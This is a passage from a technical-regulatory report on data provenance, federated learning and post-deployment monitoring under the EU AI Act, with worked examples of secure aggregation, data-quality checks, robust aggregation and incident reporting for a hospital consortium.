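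The template category for each remaining contribution depends on how the volunteer obtained it. Pages a volunteer scraped for the project count as scraped data. A private collection of letters is probably a private dataset from a third party if the volunteer hands it over. If the volunteer trains on the letters at home and sends only updates, the team never obtains the letters, so the category for other sources seems the best fit. Text a volunteer generated for the project with a chatbot is synthetic data, and the summary must name the chatbot's model.

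| Entry | Core team | Volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the shared dataset and the parts used | Yes | Only the volunteer's own part |
| Origin of pages in the shared dataset | Only what its compilers published | No |
| Origin of a volunteer's own data | Only what the volunteer reports | Yes, if the volunteer collected them or kept a record |
| Crawler, dates and respect for opt-outs | For its own crawling | For the volunteer's own crawling |
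| Largest domains in the whole run | Yes, with every volunteer's full counts | No |
| Filtering of illegal content | For data it receives | For data that stay at home |

To compile the list of domains, the team needs complete counts from every volunteer before they leave. If 400 volunteers each copy 5 megabytes from the same recipe site, the model has trained on 2 gigabytes of it, even though the site may be near the bottom of every volunteer's own list.

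The Chinese 5% rule raises a similar problem because it is unclear what counts as a source. If a thousand volunteers supply equal amounts of data and twenty send only prohibited material, the combined data is 2% prohibited and passes if treated as a single source. Treating each volunteer as a source would expose the twenty, but it would require a thousand checks, many on collections too small for a meaningful sample.

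The simplest solution is for the team to allow only the shared dataset and assign each volunteer a portion. The team can then fill in nearly every entry in the provenance record itself, provided that volunteers use the data they are assigned. If the team also wants volunteers' own data, it should accept a contribution only with a completed record. This requirement will deter some volunteers and will not stop anyone from lying, but an authority would at least see which account made the false statement.

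### Case 4: data the second developer cannot see

A company that modifies a model usually knows little about the data used to train the original. Under the template, the company therefore reports the data it added, names the original model, and links to that model's summary if there is one.

| Entry | First developer | Second developer | Company that merges the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for the original training | Yes | No; link to the summary, if any | No; link to the summary, if any |
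| Data for the continued training | No | Yes | No; link to the summary, if any |
| Data for the merger | No | No | Yes, though there may be none |
| Names of the models it started from | If any | Yes | Yes, for each merged model |

A model's summary can lack a base-model summary to link to. Bielik's summary describes the model as a fine-tuned version of one by Mistral, but Blankvoort and colleagues found no summary from Mistral. SmolLM3's summary gave no details about its base model, and they were unsure what the law requires when the base model has no summary. They did not deduct points for this. A developer that released its base model before August 2025 has until August 2027 to publish a summary, and even then it may leave gaps where the information no longer exists, provided it justifies them.

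The chain of disclosure ends permanently at any company whose modification is too small to make it a provider. A company that merges two finished models without further training may comply fully while disclosing almost nothing. It used no data of its own, so its list of sources could be empty apart from the names of the two models and any links that exist.

For a high-risk system built on the merged model, a link is less likely to be enough. The system's provider must document any pre-trained parts it took from others, but earlier developers who released open-source models without systemic risk don't have to tell the provider about their data. The provider should therefore find out how much of the data's history is documented before building the system.

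## Checking data that stay with their holders

The coordinator in case 2 never sees a scan, even if each of the twelve hospitals keeps excellent provenance records. Article 10 of the AI Act still requires the provider of a high-risk system to look for gaps and biases in its training data. Whether the coordinator can do this depends on what the hospitals send it. In the simplest arrangement, each hospital sends only a set of weights and a count of its records.

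### A round of federated averaging

Many federated projects use some version of federated averaging, which *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced for mobile phones. A round resembles one of low-communication training. The coordinator sends the current weights to selected participants, and each trains the model on its own records and returns its new weights. The coordinator then averages these to get the starting point for the next round. In federated averaging, each participant also reports how many records it used, and the coordinator gives it influence over the average in proportion to that number.

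If participant *k* has *nₖ* of the *n* records and returns the value *wₖ* for a weight, the new value is

new *w* = Σ (*nₖ* / *n*) × *wₖ*

Suppose three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records return 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for one weight. The weighted average is

(1,000 × 0.2 + 3,000 × 0.4 + 6,000 × 0.5) / 10,000 = 0.44

whereas a plain average would be about 0.37. The coordinator does the same for every other weight in the model.

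Averaging works better when everyone starts the round with the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained two small models on separate sets of handwritten digits, then averaged the models. The average was better than both models when they had started from the same weights, but much worse than either when they had started from different random weights.

The formula gives every record equal weight, so the largest hospital has 60% of the influence. This is sensible if the hospitals have similar patients. But if only the smallest hospital treats many patients from a certain ethnic group, the model may be less accurate for that group. The formula also relies on each hospital's own count. If the smallest hospital reports 10,000 records instead of 1,000, perhaps because it counted images while the others counted patients, the average drops to 0.33.

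### Secure aggregation

An update can reveal something about the records used to compute it. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, give the example of a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word. Some of the model's weights usually change only if the user has typed a particular word, so anyone who sees the update can tell which words the user typed. A hospital's update could similarly show that it has treated someone with a rare disease.

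To calculate 0.44, however, the coordinator needs only two sums: the total number of records, and the total of each hospital's number of records multiplied by its value. Secure aggregation gives it these sums while hiding the individual updates. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one hospital adds to its figure and the other subtracts.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Sum |
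|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records × value | 200 | 1,200 | 3,000 | 4,400 |
| Mask of A and B | +5,000 | −5,000 | | 0 |
| Mask of A and C | −2,000 | | +2,000 | 0 |
| Mask of B and C | | +900 | −900 | 0 |
| Number sent | 3,200 | −2,900 | 4,100 | 4,400 |

The coordinator receives the last row, adds up its numbers and divides the total by 10,000. In the real protocol, the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so each message looks completely random.

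If hospital B's connection fails before it sends its number, its masks no longer cancel and the sum is useless. The hospitals therefore split the secrets behind their masks into pieces beforehand and give one piece to each of the others, so that enough of them can reconstruct B's masks. But B's message might only be late, and the coordinator could then unmask B's number when it arrives. Each hospital therefore adds another mask of its own, and the others will help remove either kind of mask from a hospital's number, but never both. The protocol works even if a third of the participants drop out. With about 1,000 participants and a million values each, it increases traffic by 73%.

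The protection is weaker in small groups. If A and B share their figures with each other, they can subtract them from the sum and learn C's. The sum itself may also reveal that one of the hospitals has had a patient with the rare disease, though not which one.

### Does a provider have to see the data?

Someone who doubts that federated learning is compatible with Article 10 could argue as follows:

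1. The provider must examine its training data for gaps and bias.
2. To examine data, it needs access to them or to reliable facts about them.
3. Federated learning withholds the data from the provider.
4. The provider therefore cannot meet its duty.

The first premise is close to the text of the Act, and the third describes the purpose of the method. The second is also plausible, but it undermines the conclusion because it means reliable facts can substitute for access. The argument works only if the provider never receives such facts.

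In *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025), the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, point out that when training data stay with their holders, nobody can compare one source with another or check the data as a whole. It may also be hard to judge whether a source is credible. The two authorities conclude that federated projects need special procedures for data quality, and several are available.

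**Local checks.** The hospitals can agree on a common protocol that defines each diagnosis, sets the format of the scans and limits the share of missing values. Each hospital then checks its own data against it. AEPD and EDPS also recommend checking that every site converts and samples its data in the same way. In *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, a feasibility study at several clinical centres, each centre prepared its own scans and had to approve the algorithm before it ran there. The coordinator learns only that a hospital considers its data sound, and not what mistakes it has overlooked. For example, a hospital that always confuses two kinds of tumour will pass its own check.

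**Aggregate statistics.** Each hospital can report how many patients it has by age, sex and diagnosis, and how many values are missing. If only 40 of 10,000 patients are under 30, the coordinator can spot the gap without seeing any patient's record. Secure aggregation lets the coordinator see only the hospitals' combined figures, but then it cannot tell which hospital has the gap. A related technique, private set intersection, finds patients who appear in two hospitals' files without either hospital disclosing its list.

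Totals are little help in checking labels. If a hospital has marked 100 healthy patients as ill and 100 ill patients as healthy, the errors cancel out and its totals are still correct. AEPD and EDPS suggest that a participant's data are somewhat more likely to be of good quality if their statistics resemble those of the other participants. Relying on similarity is risky when the aim is to find gaps, because a hospital with unusual patients will have different statistics even though its data may be what the model lacks.

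**Shared test sets.** The coordinator can test the model on scans it is allowed to hold, or ask each hospital to test it on scans the hospital has set aside. It can also add one hospital's update to the model and see whether the results improve, much as some volunteer projects score their participants. A test may show that the model misses tumours in women under 40, but the cause could be too few scans, wrong labels or tumours that are hard to see at that age. If the people who labelled the test set made the same mistakes as those who labelled the training data, the test will not reveal them.

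**Independent inspection.** An outside radiologist can visit each hospital, draw a random sample of scans and read them again. If 2% of a hospital's labels are wrong, the chance that a sample of 150 contains at least one wrong label is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

Checking 150 scans at each of twelve hospitals means checking 1,800 in total, which is a lot of work but possible. The coordinator receives an error rate and a signed report, and no scan leaves the building. This is probably the best evidence a provider can get without access to the data. However, the inspector needs a lawful reason to see patients' records, and 150 scans give little information about rare groups. If one patient in 200 has a certain condition, there is a 47% chance that a hospital's sample includes none of them.

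**Differential privacy.** This is a protection for patients and not a check, but it affects all the checks that rely on numbers from the hospitals. Before a hospital reports a figure or an update, it adds random noise, so that the result would be almost as likely if any one patient were missing from the data. In its basic form, the definition is

P(result with her record) ≤ *e*^ε × P(result without her record)

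for every patient and every possible result, and the same must hold with the two sides exchanged. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. With ε = 0.5, the usual noise for a simple count has a standard deviation of about 2.8. A count of 3,000 patients is still accurate enough for any purpose, but a count of four may come out as one or seven. The noise therefore matters most for small groups, which are often the ones a provider has to check for bias.

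By combining these methods, a coordinator can get a fairly complete view of the data, so the argument fails for hospitals that cooperate and admit an inspector. It is much stronger for anonymous volunteers who train on their own files, because they can invent their statistics and nobody can visit them. The European standard on datasets, prEN 18284, is unfinished, so it is not yet clear how much evidence an authority will expect from the hospitals.

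### Finding a faulty hospital among hidden updates

Secure aggregation protects patients by hiding the individual updates, but those updates are also among the coordinator's best sources of information. Suppose a software fault makes hospital A return 20 instead of 0.2. A coordinator that sees all three values notices immediately, but with secure aggregation it sees only that the average has jumped to 2.42 and cannot tell which hospital is responsible. A smaller error would probably go unnoticed. The coordinator also cannot evaluate one hospital's update on a test set, because it never receives that update separately.

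*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a trade-off between privacy and robustness. A coordinator could compromise by dividing twelve hospitals into four groups of three and adding up each group's updates separately, which would narrow a fault down to three hospitals. But any two hospitals in a group could then work out the third's update.

Cryptographers have tried to avoid the trade-off with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan et al., 2025), each participant encrypts its update and proves that the values inside stay within agreed limits. The coordinator leaves out any participant whose proof fails. With a limit of 1, it would reject hospital A's value of 20 without seeing it. Participants can still misreport values within the limits, so the coordinator would accept a false value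 of 0.9.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different worry, that the coordinator itself might cheat. The coordinator sees all the updates, leaves out those that point in a very different direction from the total, and publishes a proof that it followed this rule. The paper does not try to hide updates from the coordinator, because solving everything at once would be too much for a single article. By design, the proof hides which updates the coordinator left out, and how many. A hospital could therefore verify that the coordinator followed the rule without learning whether its own patients' data had any influence on the model.

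Choi and colleagues assign the checking to a group of computers run by different parties. Each participant splits every number in its update and in some of its records into random shares, and sends each computer only one share. The number 40, for example, might become 512, −390 and −82. Together the computers score each update by how much it improves the model's accuracy on other participants' records, without any of them seeing an update or a record. They then discard the lowest-scoring updates.

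| Method | Are updates hidden from the coordinator? | What it checks | Reported costs and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armadillo | Yes | Size of each update | 37 to 55 seconds per round for 1,000 participants, in simulation; 166 to 660 kilobytes sent by each; at most about 16,000 values |
| Lesaignoux and colleagues | No | Direction of each update | Minutes to produce and verify the proofs; average loss of accuracy below 4% |
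| SLVR | Yes | Accuracy on other participants' records | Several computing parties, most of them honest; some records leave each site as shares |

Armadillo is currently too limited for the hospitals. In 2016, McMahan and colleagues were already testing an image model with 1.66 million weights, about a hundred times the size of the largest update in Ma and colleagues' tests of Armadillo. Ma and colleagues also say that very large models are out of scope. SLVR's difficulty is legal, since a hospital that may not let records leave the building would have to find out whether random shares of a record count as a record.

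The strongest evidence for SLVR comes from tests against deliberate attacks. Choi and colleagues trained a model to sort small photographs into ten categories while 10 of 100 participants tried to sabotage it. Against attackers who knew the defence, SLVR kept accuracy at about 73%, while the best of the simpler methods reached 29%. But when the ten participants trained on wrong labels, which is closer to what a careless hospital might do, every method scored between 78% and 80%. The comparison includes no undefended model, so we can't tell whether the checks caught the errors or the errors did little harm. For hospitals that know one another, a simple limit on the size of updates may be enough.

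SLVR also discards a fixed share of the updates in every round, even if every participant is honest. If twelve hospitals assume that one of them is faulty, SLVR drops the lowest-scoring hospital's update each round. That hospital could be the one whose patients differ most from the rest, and excluding its update would make the model less representative. A provider that uses any of these filters should record how often each hospital's update was left out, if the method reveals this.

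### Data checks in medical studies

Published studies show that these checks matter. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning* used five intensive-care databases to predict when patients can manage without a ventilator. The researchers kept only episodes with at least 30% of their data present, and this rule had very different effects in three of the databases.

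| Database | Episodes | Excluded | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiRID | 952,931 | 826,392 (86.7%) | 126,539 |
| eICU-CRD (208 hospitals) | 23,775 | 6,309 (26.5%) | 17,466 |
| MIMIC-IV | 12,595 | 1,228 (9.7%) | 11,367 |

HiRID still had more than four times as many episodes as the other two combined, so it would dominate an average weighted by records. The researchers describe HiRID's episodes as 45% to 55% complete, which is hard to reconcile with the exclusions unless it refers only to the episodes that remained. Between 40% and 100% of laboratory values were missing, depending on the site and the test. A coordinator told only that each site had applied the common protocol would know none of this. It should at least ask how many records each site excluded and whether the excluded patients differed from the others.

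*Federated CT foundation models for multi-center detection of lymph node metastasis* reports results separately for each test site. The models use CT scans of patients with pancreatic cancer to predict whether the cancer has spread to the lymph nodes. In the table, sensitivity is the share of patients with metastases whom the model correctly identifies, specificity is the share of patients without metastases whom it correctly identifies as not having them, and balanced accuracy is the mean of the two. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

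| Model, tested in Berlin | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at a single site | 77.3% | 0% | 38.6% |
| Federated averaging | 95.5% | 0% | 47.7% |
| The study's own federated method | 63.6% | 20.0% | 41.8% |
| Trained on pooled data | 90.9% | 19.9% | 55.4% |

The researchers conclude that their federated method recovers much of the performance of pooled training. The Berlin figures do not support this, because the federated method did worse there than random guessing, and pooled training did only slightly better than guessing. The percentages imply a test set of 32 patients, 22 of them with metastases, so the differences may well be due to chance. Still, an average over all sites could have hidden the weak results in Berlin.

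*An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, on anal cancer, took more precautions. Experts chose the variables in advance, and the researchers registered their plan before the analysis, which makes it harder to adjust a model until the results look good. They then trained the model on all centres but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each centre. The model performed consistently in these tests and on an external group of patients. Such testing is a good way to find out whether a model works at a hospital that contributed no data to it. The quality of routine clinical data was still one of the study's main limitations.

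Such care is not yet common. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, only nine used real data from several sites, while eight relied mainly on simulations, which typically divide one dataset into imaginary hospitals. Six tested the model at a site left out of training or on external data. None explicitly reported a formal analysis of fairness or subgroup results, the kind of evidence a provider would want for Article 10. In a broader review of 38 healthcare studies, *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, only five had real-world validation.

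Evidence on how much differential privacy reduces performance has the same weakness. *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification* divided one dataset into simulated sites and ran each experiment once. The researchers warn that differences of one or two percentage points may mean nothing, and that the results do not show how the method would perform across real hospitals.

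### Whether updates are personal data

Hospitals often choose federated learning to avoid sharing personal data, but AEPD and EDPS say the model updates they share instead can also be personal data. Nobody should assume that the updates or the finished model are anonymous, and the controller has to assess each case when it designs the system. The test is whether someone could extract information about a person in the training data from what the participants exchange.

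AEPD and EDPS consider sharing updates less risky than sharing the records. In their view, reconstructing the records is difficult, often impossible, and at best successful for a fraction of them. An attacker may find it easier to establish whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the model was trained only on cancer patients, this would reveal the person's diagnosis. For finished models, AEPD and EDPS refer to the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, under which a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining those data from it is insignificant. Their own report is a technical briefing and does not state an official policy of the EDPS, but a hospital would have difficulty justifying a decision to ignore it.

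The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit gives similar advice in *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024). It tells organisations to consider what an attacker could learn from a single participant's update or from changes in the model over time, and to combine federated learning with other privacy techniques if they find a risk. AEPD and EDPS list secure aggregation, differential privacy, encryption and protected hardware, and add that none is sufficient by itself.

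If the updates are personal data, the coordinator needs a legal basis for receiving them, must protect them and may not keep them longer than necessary. These requirements conflict with keeping an archive of updates to trace faults to their source. McMahan and colleagues saw no reason to store updates after use, and they were right as far as privacy is concerned. Under secure aggregation, the coordinator can archive only the sums of the updates. It can use these to rebuild every version of the shared model, but not to find out which hospital caused a problem. A coordinator that wants to keep individual updates should be able to say why it needs them and when it will delete them.

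### IEEE 3652.1 and related guides

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also publishes standards, has written several documents specifically for federated learning. The oldest is IEEE 3652.1, *Guide for Architectural Framework and Application of Federated Machine Learning* (2020). According to its abstract, the guide defines federated learning, describes its categories and the situations that suit each one, and covers performance evaluation and regulatory requirements.

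The categories affect how a provider can check the data. In horizontal federated learning, the participants hold the same kind of information about different people, like the hospitals in case 2. In vertical federated learning, they hold different information about the same people, as when a hospital has a patient's scans and an insurer has her prescriptions. These participants must match their records before training. A wrong match can combine one patient's scans with another's prescriptions, and neither participant would notice the error by checking its own files.

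IEEE 3187, released in December 2024, sets out principles, technologies and requirements for different roles in "trustworthy" federated learning. That makes it a more natural starting point for a joint project than EN 18286, which addresses nearly everything to the provider. IEEE 3127 (2025) gives guidance on security, auditability and traceability when a federated project uses a blockchain, a shared record that participants cannot easily alter. The International Telecommunication Union has cited IEEE 3652.1 as useful for its work on managing federated systems.

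All three IEEE documents are guides, which in IEEE's terminology suggest ways of working, unlike standards in the strict sense, which contain mandatory requirements. A coordinator therefore does not have to follow them, and following them does not require its data to pass any particular test. They also give no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, so under the draft of EN 18286 a coordinator that relies on one must justify the choice and show that its data meet Article 10.

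## Monitoring and changes after deployment

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and acting on evidence about a model or system in use. It is needed because a coordinator that has checked its data and tested its model does not know how the model will perform in two years, when a hospital may have bought a new scanner or begun to treat older patients. When the provider of a high-risk system has a duty to do this monitoring, the EU legal term is post-market monitoring.

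### Logging, monitoring, reporting and correction

Logging is the automatic recording of events. When the hospitals' system reads a scan, it can store the time, the version of the model and the result. Monitoring compares these records with what doctors later found, to check whether the system still works as well as it did in testing. Incident reporting means telling an authority about serious harm. Correction can mean releasing a repaired version, withdrawing the system to stop further supply, or recalling it to take copies already in use out of service.

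| Task | AI Act, high-risk systems | Draft of EN 18286 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Code of practice, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Provider builds in automatic logs (Article 12); provider and deployer each keep the logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider logs relevant data (9.4) and makes each version traceable (9.1) | Organisation decides when to log, at least while the system is in use (Annex A) | Part of monitoring |
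| Monitoring | Provider follows a written plan (Article 72); deployer watches the system in use (Article 26) | Provider, from release until nobody uses the system (9.4) | Organisation monitors the system (Annex A) and its own management (clause 9) | Signatory (Measure 3.5) |
| Reporting | Provider informs the authorities (Article 73); deployer informs the provider first (Article 26) | Provider, within fixed periods (9.5) | Organisation plans how to tell users about incidents (Annex A) | Signatory informs the AI Office (Commitment 9) |
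| Correction | Provider corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls the system (Article 20) | Provider reviews changes (9.3) and removes causes of nonconformities (9.6) | Organisation removes causes of nonconformities (clause 10) | Signatory reassesses the risks and its safeguards |

The Act places none of these duties on providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk, so the volunteers in case 3 probably have no legal duty to monitor their model. The Commission can still ask any provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

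The start date of the duties for high-risk systems is less clear. The 2026 amendment postponed most of Chapter III, including the articles on logs and correction, but not Articles 72 and 73. So Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* records that monitoring and incident reporting became applicable on 2 August 2026 for systems under the product laws in Annex I. But Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, was also postponed, and the more sensible reading is that Articles 72 and 73 have little practical effect until it applies, in December 2027 or August 2028.

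The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template for the plan by 2 September 2027, instead of the binding template the European Union originally intended. Providers who want help sooner can use a guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*, the guide describes periodic accuracy tests and a system that turns operating data into indicators and raises automatic alerts.

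The Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs and requires a longer period if the system's purpose calls for one. A tumour that the hospitals' system misses in January may not be found until the following winter, so a hospital that deletes its logs in July would lose the record of what the system reported.

ISO/IEC 24970 is the international standard for logging in AI systems. It covers what a system should be able to log and how to structure the records, which would help a coordinator compare logs from twelve hospitals. It was a draft in 2025. CEN-CENELEC's draft of EN 18286 refers providers to ISO/IEC 24970, but the European standard on logging was still unfinished in October 2026.

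In the United States, NIST's work on monitoring is advisory. Its AI Risk Management Framework recommends monitoring systems in production and planning for user feedback, incidents and decommissioning. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, second public draft, January 2025) recommends that developers collect and respond to information about misuse after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4, 2026) discusses open problems.

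### Deadlines for serious incidents

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

| Incident | AI Act and draft of EN 18286 | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
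| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

These deadlines are maximums. Under CEN-CENELEC's draft, the provider must report once it has established a link between the system and the harm, or considers one reasonably plausible, and it can send an incomplete report first. Under the Act, the 15 days run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If a deployer waits ten days before telling the provider, the provider could therefore have only five days left to report.

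Most providers of high-risk systems report to a national authority. Since the 2026 amendment, some report to the AI Office instead, mainly companies that developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law. Manufacturers report patient harm under the Medical Device Regulation, which also sets reporting deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days.

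According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers of models with systemic risk report serious incidents to the AI Office under Article 55, and the European Commission has published a separate template for these reports. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* points out that the Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover these models. A single failure could therefore require two reports, one from the provider of the system and one from the provider of the model.

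*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticizes the draft guidance for assuming that each incident involves one system and one cause. Its examples are systems that interact in use, such as pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another until prices rose. Merging models from different developers raises a similar problem. Combining the weights of two models that each work well can produce a fault, and each developer could then truthfully report that its own model was sound.

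### What monitoring needs in practice

Monitoring requires data on how people use the system and what happens afterwards. It also requires a baseline measurement of how well the system worked at release, a threshold for deciding when a decline calls for action, and somebody with the power to act. A company that trains a model alone and offers it only through its own website has most of these, though it may not learn what users do with the answers.

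| Need | Case 2: hospitals | Case 3: volunteers | Case 4: successive developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data on use | Hospitals have the scans and later diagnoses | Public comments and fault reports | Each company sees at most its own users |
| Baseline | Coordinator's test results, preferably for each hospital | Published test scores | Own tests, plus whatever earlier developers published |
| Threshold | Coordinator sets it; hospitals measure against it | Core team can set one but has little to measure | Each company sets its own |
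| Power to act | Coordinator can issue a new version; a hospital can stop using the system | Team can warn users and publish a new version | A company can withdraw its own model but not its ancestors |

In case 2, neither side can monitor the system alone. Under clause 9.4 of CEN-CENELEC's draft, a provider that cannot detect problems without its deployers must put monitoring requirements in the instructions for use where these are necessary to reduce risk. The provider must also have procedures for deployers to report serious incidents and suspend use.

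Outcome data can also be misleading. If the system and the doctor both miss a tumour, the patient may never have another examination, and the hospital won't count the error. The hospitals could have a second radiologist read a random sample of the scans that the system marked as clear, though this would take staff time.

The volunteers' core team may know how often people have downloaded the weights, but not what they use the model for or how often its answers are wrong. A company that hosts the model for paying customers might know much more, but it has no general duty to tell the team. The team can withdraw the model by taking the files down, but it has no practical way to recall existing copies.

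Suppose the merged model in case 4 recommends a dangerous dose of a common medicine. The company that merged it can ask both original models the same question. If only one gives the wrong dose, the fault probably comes from that model's training, but only its developer can look for the faulty documents, and the developer may not have kept them or may not reply.

Under the 2026 amendment, when another company becomes the provider of an existing system under Article 25, for example by substantially modifying a high-risk system, the first provider must now disclose known limitations and failure modes and give technical access for testing. The rule applies to AI systems, so it may not help a company that merges models. It also does not apply if the first provider has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

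A company that builds a system on someone else's general-purpose model can also complain to the Commission. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the channel, which covers suspected infringements of Articles 53 to 55. A wrong answer about medicines is not in itself an infringement, but refusing to supply required documentation could be. Companies can use their contracts to agree in advance how to share incident data.

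### A performance breach at one hospital

Suppose the hospitals' specification allows the system to miss up to 5% of lung tumours above 6 millimetres, and the system missed 4% in testing. Each hospital confirms 60 such tumours per quarter. A system that misses exactly 5% would miss three of them on average but sometimes more by chance, so the threshold for action has to allow for this variation.

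If the coordinator investigated every hospital with four or more misses, it would investigate about 35% of hospitals each quarter even if the system met its specification. A threshold of eight reduces this to 1%, so the coordinator chooses eight. However, real problems can then go undetected. If the system's miss rate at one hospital doubles to 10%, the chance of reaching eight misses in a given quarter is only about one in four. The coordinator should therefore also look at the total for the whole year.

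In the third quarter, one hospital reports nine misses out of 60, or 15%. The other eleven together report 27 out of 660, or 4.1%. If the hospitals reported through secure aggregation, the coordinator would receive only the combined figure of 36 misses out of 720, exactly 5%, and would do nothing.

The hospital and the coordinator then take these steps:

1. The hospital informs the coordinator and stops using the system. Its radiologists read every scan without it.
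2. The coordinator saves the current version and its logs and postpones the next update. Both the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation forbid changes that could obscure the cause of a serious incident before the authorities have been informed.
3. Doctors re-examine the nine patients. If a late diagnosis has caused serious harm, the coordinator reports it within the legal period, even if it has not yet found the cause.
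4. The logs show that all nine scans came from a scanner the hospital installed in spring. The coordinator asks the other hospitals whether they use the same type, because clause 9.6 of the draft requires a provider to determine how far a nonconformity extends.
5. Hospitals with scans from that type of scanner use them in a new round of training. The coordinator tests the new version on scans from both old and new machines, then releases it.
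6. After another quarter, the coordinator checks whether the misses at the first hospital have fallen.

If the tumours are at least as easy to see on the new scanner's images, the cause may be something else, such as a software update that changed the images' contrast. The hospital should not resume using the system until it has confirmed by testing that the repair worked.

### When a change is a substantial modification

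Retraining the system in step 5 changes a product that has already passed a conformity assessment. The provider must repeat the assessment if the change is a substantial modification, meaning an unforeseen change that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A redesigned menu would normally affect neither. Extending the system to kidney tumours would change its purpose. Retraining it for a new scanner would not, but could affect its accuracy, so the need for a new assessment may depend on whether the provider planned for the retraining.

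If a system stays the same but becomes less accurate because the patients have changed, the decline can be a nonconformity that the provider has to correct, although it is not a modification.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning after release, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the first conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. CEN-CENELEC's draft suggests what to include: the expected changes, the data and test methods, numerical limits for accepting results, the update process, and a risk assessment. It uses "can" for all of these, which is misleading because under the Act a provider that leaves the changes out of its documentation cannot rely on the exemption.

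If a federated system kept learning separately at each of twelve hospitals and updated weekly, it would produce 624 versions a year. The draft requires the technical documentation to reflect all versions of the product, including planned changes. A program could record each version automatically, but testing each one is harder. A hospital that confirms 60 tumours a quarter confirms fewer than five a week, far too few to show whether this week's version is worse than the last.

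Small changes also add up. If the plan lets each update lower the detection rate by half a percentage point from the previous version, ten updates could lower it by five points without breaking the rule. The coordinator should therefore compare every version with the original baseline, and the draft suggests assessing the cumulative impact of all planned changes. Updates can also create a feedback loop, a risk that Article 15 requires providers to reduce as far as possible. If the system misses a tumour and a doctor who trusts it records the lung as healthy, training the next update on that record will reinforce the error.

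For most hospitals, it would probably be safer to collect the local improvements, test them together and release one new version every few months. Local learning makes sense where hospitals differ greatly, but each site needs a fixed test set, limits on updates, and a way to return to an earlier version.

The United States has more experience with planned changes to medical devices. In December 2022, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans. In its guidance for AI-enabled devices, first issued in final form in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers for a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. These contents resemble those in the European draft. The FDA also expects manufacturers to state whether updates will be automatic and whether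 they will differ between clinical sites. Once the agency has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application.

The main difference is who reviews the plan. In the United States, the FDA reviews it before the device goes on sale. Under the AI Act, most providers of systems in the areas listed in Annex III review their own plans through internal control. Because the hospitals' system is a high-risk medical device, it would probably face an outside review in Europe too.

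Continuous learning also matters for systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin, since they lose their exemption if their design changes significantly. The amendment does not specify whether continuous learning counts as a design change. A provider could argue that the design is the learning procedure, which has not changed, but that argument weakens as the system's behaviour diverges from that of the version first sold.

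### Monitoring and reporting in practice

A hospital can use its own data to discover that a medical prediction tool performs worse than its developer reported. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a tool that hundreds of American hospitals were using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the tool ranked the patient with sepsis as higher risk 63% of the time, while its developer had reported 76% to 83%. It missed 67% of sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. The study covers a single hospital system and cannot show how well the tool worked elsewhere, which is also a reason to measure performance at each site.

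Many hospitals do not test the predictive models they use. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reports that, among surveyed hospitals that used such models, 61% had tested their accuracy on local data and 44% had tested them for bias. A coordinator that relies on hospitals for monitoring should not assume that they already have the staff for it.

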